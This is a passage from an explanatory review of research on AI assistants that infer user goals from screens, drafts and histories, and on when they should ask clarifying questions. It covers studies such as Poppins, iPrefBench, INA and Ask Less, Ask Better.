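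Only 2.2% of the choices were goals that participants had written themselves. The list may have lacked the right goal more often than that, since writing a goal takes more effort than clicking on one. A broad objective such as "Enhance technical clarity" is also hard to reject, because it would suit almost any technical draft.

The contexts were probably easier than average too. Participants chose which screenshots to submit, and the second study asked them for moments when AI might help. In the first study, the script also favoured screenshots that showed the task clearly and suited AI assistance. An assistant that ran all day would come across many screens with no clear goal, or with a goal it couldn't help with.

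When people were at an early stage, such as brainstorming, or doing something simple, such as reading a text, they often preferred the tool designs made without an objective. For a piece of fiction, the plain model might suggest a "character voice generator", while the model given an objective might suggest a "character development framework". Someone who wants a quick idea may find a framework too much work. For feedback, Lam and colleagues found no type of task in which one version consistently did better, so people's preferences there may depend more on the person than on the task.

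The researchers also tested the ranking step by having the system generate 1, 10 or 100 candidates and keep the best. People preferred the candidate chosen from the larger set about 60% of the time in both studies. In the second study, going from 10 candidates to 100 added little. Choices made using a generic instruction to pick the best candidate agreed only moderately with the ranking based on the objective, but the researchers did not ask people which method's choices they preferred.

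### Seventeen writers try Poppins

Seventeen students, including the 14 from the first study, then spent an hour using the system on their own writing. Their tasks included a short story, a scholarship application and a manga translation. They used Poppins-experts and an ordinary chat window with the same underlying model, in random order, before trying Poppins-tools.

| Rated in the top two of seven categories | Chat | Poppins-experts | Poppins-tools |
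|---|---|---|---|
| Usefulness | 64.7% | 82.4% | 64.7% |
| Overall quality | 64.7% | 88.2% | 58.8% |
| Control over the result | 52.9% | 70.6% | 76.5% |

Lam and colleagues report that Poppins-experts scored significantly higher than chat on overall quality, with average ratings of 2.0 and 1.41 on the scale from −3 to 3. They found no significant difference in usefulness, relevance or control. They describe the analysis as exploratory, and the test statistic they give (z = −1.75) would normally not be significant in a two-sided test. Poppins-experts also differed from chat in much more than the objective, since it had web searches, several points of view and a purpose-built display.

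The interviews are more informative. One student used language models only for tasks they could explain clearly, and others said Poppins had put into words something they wanted but couldn't express. "I just didn't know until I saw it," one said. A list of possible goals can therefore help users who have no good answer to an open question. It could also create a goal the user didn't already have, as with the questions in GATE.

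The students quickly confirmed any goal that wasn't noticeably wrong. Some hovered over a setting or talked about changing a tool, then left it alone. Editing took several clicks, and a new tool could take minutes. The high ratings for control may therefore reflect options people liked having but seldom used. Lam and colleagues worry that such a system could draw people towards goals that suit a language model, such as producing a document instead of thinking something through. They suggest that the system sometimes pause so users can write their goals unaided.

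An accurate objective can also lead to the wrong kind of help. Eleven of the students preferred Poppins-experts and six preferred Poppins-tools. Many of the eleven just wanted written feedback. One student objected strongly to the system presenting opinions as those of real experts who had never expressed them.

### Writing partners that choose their moment

Poppins starts work when the user clicks a button. In *Designing Proactive Thought Partners for Writing*, Zhang, Davis and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind and Cornell University studied assistants that monitor a draft and decide when to comment. Sixteen employees of a large software company used such a system for a week on writing of their own choice.

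Each writer began a session by describing its goal. They also created "partners" by giving each one a role and describing in ordinary words when it should help. One partner, for example, suggested what a story's protagonist might be thinking, whenever that would be useful. Because the writers had already supplied the goal and the types of help they expected to need, the system only had to infer which type suited the moment.

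The system checked for partners to suggest whenever a writer paused for five seconds, finished a sentence or selected some text. A language model read the session's goal, the draft and the last 15 seconds of typing, then chose at most two partners whose conditions were met. Each appeared as a small tag beside the text and faded after 15 seconds. If the writer clicked a tag, that partner described what the writer seemed to be doing and asked a question about it. The writer could also tell the partner to change the draft.

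| What triggered the offer | Offers | Ignored | Opened only | Partner told to edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause | 660 | 64% | 23% | 12% |
| End of a sentence | 295 | 56% | 15% | 29% |
| Selected text | 145 | 35% | 10% | 54% |
| All | 1,100 | 58% | 20% | 22% |

Writers most often ignored offers that followed a pause, perhaps because they were concentrating or rereading. Selecting text is a much better clue than pausing because it shows which words the writer is thinking about.

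The design made offers easy to ignore, so the 58% is not a failure rate. Writers saw only the partner's name and symbol before deciding, so they judged the timing and type of help without reading the suggestion. In their diaries, they rated the system an average of 8.1 out of 10 for helpfulness and 7.9 for timing. The table can't show missed opportunities, such as the moment one writer recalled when a partner should have appeared but didn't.

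Opening with a description of what the writer was doing let people check the inference, as Poppins's visible objective did. It gave one writer confidence that the suggestion would be relevant. Another found it unnecessary: "I know what I write; I just want to know what goes next."

Zhang and colleagues had no comparison group, so their study can't show that the partners improved anyone's writing. All the participants already used AI for writing, and they had to keep confidential work out of the system, which probably excluded much of their most important writing.

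In *AToM CoWriter*, Yoshida, Tateno and colleagues (2026) tested what a writer's behaviour reveals beyond the text on the page. Their assistant for short-story writers uses pauses, deletions and cursor movements, as well as the draft, to infer which of six mental activities the writer is engaged in, such as generating ideas, organising them or revising. It then selects up to three of 14 kinds of support. A writer who keeps deleting the same sentence could get different help from one who has stopped at the end of a scene, even if their drafts look alike.

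Ten people used this system and a version that selected support from the document alone. They engaged substantially more with the suggestions when the system also used their behaviour. This suggests that a single screenshot leaves out useful evidence, although more engagement doesn't necessarily mean better stories. In a separate study, 11 people compared the system with writing their own prompts. It helped them explore ideas and express themselves, but some struggled with its timing and with keeping control. The system offered help after a short pause in typing, so stopping to think could also trigger it.

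### Reading a goal from a sequence of screens

A sequence of screens shows what someone did as well as where they ended up. In *Identifying User Goals From UI Trajectories*, Berkovitch, Efros and Caduri (2024) gave language models a series of screens and the user's action on each, and asked them to describe the user's goal in detail. This reverses the job of a computer-using agent, which receives a goal and produces the actions, so researchers can reuse the data collected for training such agents. At the time, Google's and OpenAI's models did worse than people.

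The same group at Google Research then tried to make the task work on models small enough to run on a phone. Cohen, Halpern and colleagues (2025), in *Small Models, Big Results*, split it into two stages:

1. A small model summarises each interaction, using the screens just before and after it for context. It lists the relevant details on the screen and what the user did. It writes any guess about the user's purpose in a separate field, which the system throws away.
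2. A second small model, trained for the purpose, reads all the summaries and writes one sentence describing the goal.

Asking for a guess and then discarding it keeps speculation out of the factual summary. The researchers took a similar precaution in training. Some of the correct answers contained details that the summaries had missed, and training on these answers taught the second model to invent details. Removing the extra details from the answers made its descriptions more precise.

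To score a description, Cohen and colleagues split both it and the true goal into small facts. "A flight from London to Kigali" contains two, the origin and the destination. The table gives F1 scores, which combine precision and recall over these facts.

| Model and method | Websites | Android apps |
|---|---|---|
| Small model, reasoning step by step | 0.66 | 0.59 |
| Small model, trained on whole sequences | 0.65 | 0.61 |
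| Small model, two stages | 0.75 | 0.63 |
| Large model, reasoning step by step | 0.73 | 0.63 |

The small model was Gemini 1.5 Flash 8B and the large one Gemini 1.5 Pro, both now several generations old. With two stages, the small model matched the large one, which cost over 30 times as much per token. A phone could therefore infer goals without sending its screens to a company's servers. Using published speeds, the researchers estimate that a version of the method could deliver the goal about a quarter of a second after the user's last action. Poppins is far slower, partly because it also produces the help.

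Even people can't always recover a goal from the screens. In earlier work by the group, two people's descriptions of the same sequence matched only 80% of the time for websites and 76% for phones. The same clicks can fit several goals, and sometimes the actions don't reveal the goal at all. For example, one person's task was to delete every email from a certain sender, but there were none to delete.

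The people in these datasets were also following instructions, and those in the website data stayed on one site. Ordinary users move between apps and change their minds. In a blog post about the work, Cohen and Halpern (2026) imagine someone who looked up music festivals across Europe and is now searching for a flight to London. An assistant could offer to find festivals in London on those dates, but only if it still had a record of the earlier search. *Act2Intention* (Yan, Ding and Li, 2026) has since provided a phone dataset of 72,511 intentions and more than 700,000 actions across 52 apps, linked in continuous sequences so that agents can learn to predict what a person will want next.

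In *GUIDE*, Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested models on less predictable work. They recorded 67.5 hours of 54 novices thinking aloud as they did open-ended tasks in programs such as Photoshop and Excel. Eight models then used silent clips of the recordings to pick the person's immediate goal from four options. The best, Claude Sonnet 4.5, was right 71% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. The correct answers came from what the novices had said as they worked, so this result doesn't depend on anyone agreeing with a goal the system had suggested. It supports the claim that current work often reveals the current goal, though models still make many mistakes in inferring it.

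The models were much worse at detecting when someone needed help. People needed it in 66% of the clips, so always answering "yes" would have been right 66% of the time. Only Gemini 2.5 Pro did better, at 70%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 detected just 9% of the cases where people needed help. Models often misclassified repeated clicks, hesitation and undoing as confident progress. Undoing the same change several times may indicate confusion, but careful designers do it too.

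Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose the right kind of help much more often when it knew the user's goal. It was right 55% of the time from the video alone, 62% when Yang and colleagues also told it the user's state, such as exploring or frustrated, and 83% when they added the goal. Some of this improvement may be artificial, because the researchers derived the goals and the kinds of help from the same spoken comments. In ordinary use, the assistant would have to infer the goal itself and would sometimes get it wrong.

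These errors are a reason to separate understanding the screen from deciding to step in. *Deep Personalization* (2026) describes an assistant that runs on the user's own computer. Its instructions tell a model to infer the user's immediate goal but forbid it from deciding whether to help. The model receives several timestamped screenshots and sometimes a note of what happened just before. It must cite visible evidence of progress or difficulty. The timestamps let it distinguish someone who has spent four minutes on an error message from someone who has just seen it, even if their final screenshots are the same.

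## What each approach costs, and how they can be combined

An assistant can ask what a user wants, consult their history, estimate their utilities or read their current work. These approaches differ partly in when they burden the user. Each question takes the user time to answer. Consulting a history takes no effort from the user, but the history takes weeks to build up and leaves a lasting record. The table describes a typical version of each approach.

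| | Asking | Interaction history | Utility model | Current context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **User effort** | Highest: reading and answering | Little, apart from correcting mistakes | Little if the system learns from choices, high if users set the numbers | None, or one click |
| **Data needed first** | None | Past work of a similar kind | Many choices, and an assumption about how people choose | The open document or screen |
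| **Delay** | Until the user replies | Short, as learning can run in the background | Short after training, longer if the system simulates outcomes | From under a second to about three minutes |
| **Response to a changed goal** | Immediate, if the assistant asks again | Slow, as the old pattern persists | Slow if the utilities are fixed | Fast, once the change affects the work |
| **Typical error** | Asking about the wrong thing, or getting an answer the user has not thought through | Applying an old or irrelevant preference | Treating a habit or mistake as a preference | Choosing a plausible goal that is not the user's |
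| **Privacy cost** | Low, as the user decides what to reveal | Medium to high | Medium: a record of choices | Low for one document, high for constant watching |
| **Seeing and correcting the inference** | Easy | Easy if the memories are in words and complete | Hard, as the user must judge numbers | Easy if the system displays its guess |

History and context are useful together because they tend to fail for different reasons. An assistant relying on history can misjudge what a user wants when they are doing something unusual, and one relying on context can't distinguish between two goals that would produce the same screen.

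### What a question is worth

The writer who typed "help me with this section" wants a stronger argument. Suppose a wrong edit wastes 10 minutes and a question takes 1 minute to read and answer. As before, the assistant's priors are 0.5 for shortening, 0.3 for the argument and 0.2 for grammar, and a reviewer's comment about the argument is open on the screen.

| What the assistant does | Best guess | Chance it is wrong | Expected loss |
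|---|---|---|---|
| Guesses from the priors | Shorten | 0.50 | 5.0 minutes |
| Guesses after seeing the comment | Strengthen the argument | 0.23 | 2.3 minutes |
| Asks | – | 0 | 1.0 minute |

Asking is best here as long as a question takes no more than about 2.3 minutes of the user's time. That limit is the value of information from the LookOut example, measured in minutes.

As with REVOIR's itinerary, the result depends on how easily the user can correct a mistake. If a question takes one minute, asking is worthwhile here only when a wrong edit wastes more than about 4.4 minutes.

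The value of asking also depends on whether the writer can answer. If they can't, the question wastes a minute and the assistant still has to guess. If the probability of a useful answer is *a*, asking has an expected loss of 1 + (1 − *a*) × 2.3 minutes, which is lower than the expected loss from guessing only when *a* is above about 0.44.

### When history points to the wrong goal

Now suppose the writer has mostly asked for grammar fixes in the past, so the priors are 0.7 for grammar, 0.2 for the argument and 0.1 for shortening. An assistant that relied on history alone would correct the grammar. It would expect to lose 3 minutes on average, but in this case it would lose 10.

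The open comment changes the assistant's choice. With the same likelihoods as before (0.8 for the argument and 0.1 for the others), the products of prior and likelihood are 0.16 for the argument, 0.07 for grammar and 0.01 for shortening. The argument's posterior is 0.16 ÷ 0.24, or about 0.67. The assistant now chooses the right goal, but with slightly less confidence than it had in the wrong one. Its expected loss has risen to 3.3 minutes, so asking a question is worth a little more than before.

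*IntPro* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trained small language models to decide in each case whether to consult the user's history. The models identified the intention behind a passage someone had highlighted, a line spoken by a scripted character or a post on the Chinese social network Weibo. A reader who highlights a term, for example, might want a definition or the history of the idea. IntPro either answers from the current context alone, or writes possible explanations of the behaviour and searches the same person's records for similar ones before answering.

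In the final stage of training, a model makes eight attempts at each case. If six succeed, the case is probably easy. A correct answer then earns a bonus of 0.75 without history or 0.25 with it. A wrong answer loses 0.25 without history or 0.75 with it. If only two attempts succeed, the figures for answers with and without history swap, which encourages the model to search the history.

The table compares three policies for one trained model, along with two reference points.

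| Use of history | Highlights | Dialogue | Weibo posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 49% | 67% | 76% |
| Always | 45% | 67% | 77% |
| When IntPro chooses | 51% | 70% | 80% |
| At random, equally often | 48% | 67% | 76% |
| Perfect choice between the two answers | 58% | 76% | 86% |

IntPro used history in 12% of the highlight cases, 20% of the dialogue cases and 45% of the Weibo cases. It did better than using history at random at the same rate, so it had learned something about when history helps. In one case, the speaker's earlier praise helped the model recognise that "You are really good" was sincere rather than sarcastic. In another, a history full of denials led it to misread the advice "Just do nothing" as opposition.

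Human annotators had labelled the intentions in these records, but an ordinary assistant's history would lack such labels. Liu and colleagues also tested only the inference of intentions, so we don't know whether it would have led to better help for users.

### Asking and memory on the same tasks

Few studies compare asking with memory on the same tasks, because most benchmarks give an agent either a history or someone to question. *iPrefBench* (Ning, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) comes closest. It contains 130 incomplete requests for agents operating a simulated iPhone, which holds 3,051 recorded events from its invented owner. Every missing detail is either recoverable from those events or known only to the user. If the user says "book me my usual restaurant for tomorrow", the agent can find the restaurant in past reservations but has to ask about the time and the number of people.

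Giving Qwen 3.8-27B, an open-weight model, the 50 most relevant events from the history raised the share of recoverable details it got right from 35% to 63%. Giving it the full history brought no further improvement. Its score on details that only the user knew barely changed.

Asking had nearly the opposite effect. The researchers added a phase before the work began in which the agent had to look for gaps that history could not fill and ask about them.

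| Agent | Whole task right | Recoverable details right | User-only details right | Questions per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 39% | 74% | 42% | 0.24 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, with the phase | 54% | 74% | 82% | 1.37 |
| Qwen 3.8-27B | 26% | 62% | 29% | 0.21 |
| Qwen 3.8-27B, with the phase | 35% | 66% | 65% | 0.84 |

This is good evidence that the two approaches supply different information and neither can replace the other. But the extra questions were poorly targeted. With the phase, fewer than half of Claude Sonnet 5's requests for information got a new detail that only the user knew.

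A user's history can also lead an agent to guess too often. Qwen asked about 34% of the details only the user knew, but this fell to 21% as it received more history. Agents responded better to visible obstacles, asking 2.3 times as many questions as usual when the user's preferred option was unavailable.

The test probably makes learning from history look better than it is, because it used only one invented user and the researchers edited the records where the evidence for a preference was weak or mixed. Real histories are messier, and a real user would tire of questions.

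*VitaBench 2.0* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also tests asking and memory together, in sequences of delivery, shopping and travel tasks for 56 invented users. It does not score the two separately, but it does test models both with the full history and with condensed notes. DeepSeek-V4-Pro succeeded in 46% of attempts when it could read everything and 43% when it kept its own notes. The much weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo rose from 14% to 23% with notes. Condensing a history may help a model that struggles with long texts, but lose details that a better model could have used.

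### A stated goal and a watched screen

*State Your Intention to Steer Your Attention* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) presents the Intent Assistant (INA), which combines asking with observation to help people stay on task. The user types an intention, such as "study", and a language model asks up to two questions about it. INA then checks a screenshot every two seconds and scores how far the activity departs from the intention. If the user seems to have been distracted for four seconds, a polite notification suggests returning to the task. The user can mark each notification as right or wrong.

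The researchers tested these parts on 77 hours of recorded computer use, in which they had spliced together pieces of different tasks.

| Information besides the typed intention and the screen | Accuracy in detecting distraction |
|---|---|
| None | 80.5% |
| Corrections from the user | 84.5% |
| Answers to the questions | 87.1% |
| Both | 87.8% |

Asking two questions at the start improved the interpretation of everything that followed, and corrections then added little. Splicing probably made the test easier than real life, where a distraction may resemble the task. The simulated corrections also caught every false alarm, so real ones would help less.

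Twenty-two people then used three programs for a week each: INA, a simple reminder of their stated intention, and a program that only recorded activity. They were off task 10.4% of the time with INA and 16.6% with the reminder, but this was measured by the same language model that INA uses to detect distraction. People's own ratings of how well they had kept to their intention differed less, at 4.44 out of 5 with INA and 4.23 with the reminder.

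They also found INA more disruptive than either alternative. Some said its questions had turned a vague plan into a concrete one, but others resented answering them at every session. "Why am I inputting this again?" one wondered. Another switched INA off when making payments.

### Fewer and better questions

An assistant that remembered earlier answers could avoid some of that repetition. Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Less, Ask Better*, tested this idea within single conversations. They first needed a measure of what each question costs the user:

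cost = 1 + (1 − r ÷ 20) + (1 − v ÷ 10)

Here r is how easy the question is to read and answer, from 0 to 20, and v is how valuable the answer is likely to be, from 0 to 10. A language model assigns both. A clear question about something only the user knows might have r = 18 and v = 9, which gives an effort score of 1.2. A muddled question about something the agent could look up might have r = 10 and v = 1, which gives 2.4. People compared pairs of conversations with equal numbers of questions and judged which took more effort. Excluding ties, their judgments matched this measure 75% of the time.

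The researchers then tried several policies with eight models on customer-service and shopping tasks. The table gives averages on scales from 0 to 100.

| Policy | Task reward | Cost to the user |
|---|---|---|
| Unlimited questions | 49.4 | 29.5 |
| At most one to three questions | 44.7 | 13.7 |
| The same limits, with each question checked against memory | 43.9 | 12.0 |

The limit made most of the difference, more than halving the cost while keeping about nine-tenths of the reward. The memory check approves a question, replaces it with a better one or blocks it if the answer is already available. It stores the user's replies word for word and separately from facts the agent has looked up, so the agent does not mistake "a larger size is in stock" for "the user wants a larger size". Checking questions without this memory lowered the reward and the value of the questions at equal cost.

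*Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compares the expected benefit of each question with the burden it puts on the user. This method matched or beat hand-tuned rules in four kinds of task. But when Zhang and colleagues adapted it for their own tests, it reduced the reward to 47.4 and slightly increased the burden on the user, to 30.7. Their version estimated how much a question would reveal about the user's needs, rather than how much the answer would improve the result.

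Over a longer period, an assistant could learn how often each person wants to be asked. *Why Bother Me Again?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested this over 99 sessions, using four simulated users who were based on television characters and reacted to the assistant's behaviour. Systems that searched stored memories did no better than systems with no memory. Keeping notes in files helped, but the assistant then over-personalised, applying work preferences to personal matters or the reverse. Even when the right preference was available, models often kept to their default behaviour.

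These results suggest that the assistant should first read the current context and consult history only if several goals remain likely. It should then ask the user a question if a wrong guess would waste more time than asking, and display the goal it has chosen so that the user can correct it. For our writer, the assistant might ask one question, "Shall I work on the reviewer's point about the argument?", and show the answer beside the new draft. None of these studies has tested the whole sequence with real users.

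### How questions affect the user's checking

Asking has another drawback that none of these calculations includes. *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 180 people. Half used an assistant that asked two questions before making a recommendation, and the other half got a recommendation immediately. Each person made three everyday decisions, such as choosing an apartment, and two of the three recommendations broke one of the stated requirements.

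People who had answered questions felt better understood and were more satisfied. They also spent less time checking the recommendations and accepted more of them unchanged, including wrong ones. They were especially likely to miss a mistake related to a question. For example, an assistant might ask whether someone wants to install a smart lock themselves and follow their preference, but still miss the installation deadline.

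The recommendations that followed questions were also more personal, so the questions may not explain the whole effect. Either way, user satisfaction is a poor test of whether asking improved the work. An assistant that has asked about the writer's argument should still show how the draft meets the word limit and addresses the reviewer's other points.

### Would a stronger model need to ask less?

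A stronger model can infer more from the same evidence. In *iPrefBench*, Claude Opus 5 got 76% of the recoverable details right, compared with 62% for Qwen 3.8-27B. A stronger model can also find more evidence on its own and produce drafts faster, so a wrong guess wastes less time, but the user still takes just as long to read the draft.

No model can recover a fact that the evidence does not contain. In the writer's first example, even a perfect reasoner with only the priors and the open comment would be wrong 23% of the time. Claude Opus 5, the most successful of the seven agents, asked the most questions, but it still asked about just 44% of the details that only the user knew.

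Models often fail to ask even when they should be able to tell something is missing. Ning and colleagues found that Qwen's reasoning often raised the option of asking and then settled on a guess. In other cases the agent never treated the missing detail as a choice. When a request to book a round trip gave no dates, it left the app's default dates in place. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) describes a simpler test, in which the researchers removed the thing a question referred to. Five models asked for clarification or declined to answer only 34% of the time, with little difference between them.

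Better models may therefore ask better questions without asking fewer. In the tests by Zhang and colleagues, GPT-6 Astra and Grok 4.6 gained more than twice as much reward per unit of burden on the user as any other model, and how often a model asked did not predict how much it gained. Training can also help smaller models. In *Asking What Matters* (2026), a model with 8 billion parameters, trained to ask relevant questions that users could answer, matched GPT-5 on coding tasks while asking an average of 3.0 questions to GPT-5's 5.1.

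### Users who have not decided

Sometimes the user doesn't know the missing details either. Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin (2026), in *Beyond expert users*, asked 25 people about ten features of a sweater they might buy, such as its neckline and material. For each feature, people could state a preference or ask for examples or an explanation. Nobody could state all ten preferences unaided. People stated a preference 85% of the time after seeing examples and 75% of the time after an explanation.

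The researchers then simulated shoppers like these, who could recognise the right product only if the conversation had taught them enough about it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 found the right item 94% of the time when it was given every preference in advance. After up to five turns of conversation, the shopper got the right item only 28% of the time. The agents asked many questions and showed examples, but they hardly ever explained a technical feature without being asked.

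When GPT-4.1 mini was also given the shopper's past ratings, its average success fell from 36% to 24%. Replacing its product descriptions with complete ones raised success to 46%, because the shoppers learned about features they had not considered.

Kim and colleagues trained models for the same situation by rewarding a reply for each new preference it helped a simulated user discover. In creative writing, their best version of the small Llama model uncovered 42% of the preferences that separated the models, compared with 37% for CollabLLM. CollabLLM mostly asked questions that the simulated users could not yet answer.

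In a study with 75 people, 84% of those who used the trained model rated the interaction at least 8 out of 10, compared with 80% for the original model. Each group had about 25 people, so that is a difference of one person. Some participants found the options overwhelming or "a bit standardised".

A writer who can't say what is wrong with an argument could still compare a version that adds evidence with one that narrows the claim. The assistant needs to make the versions clearly different and let the writer reject both, since picking the less bad of two poor versions is weak evidence of what the writer wants.
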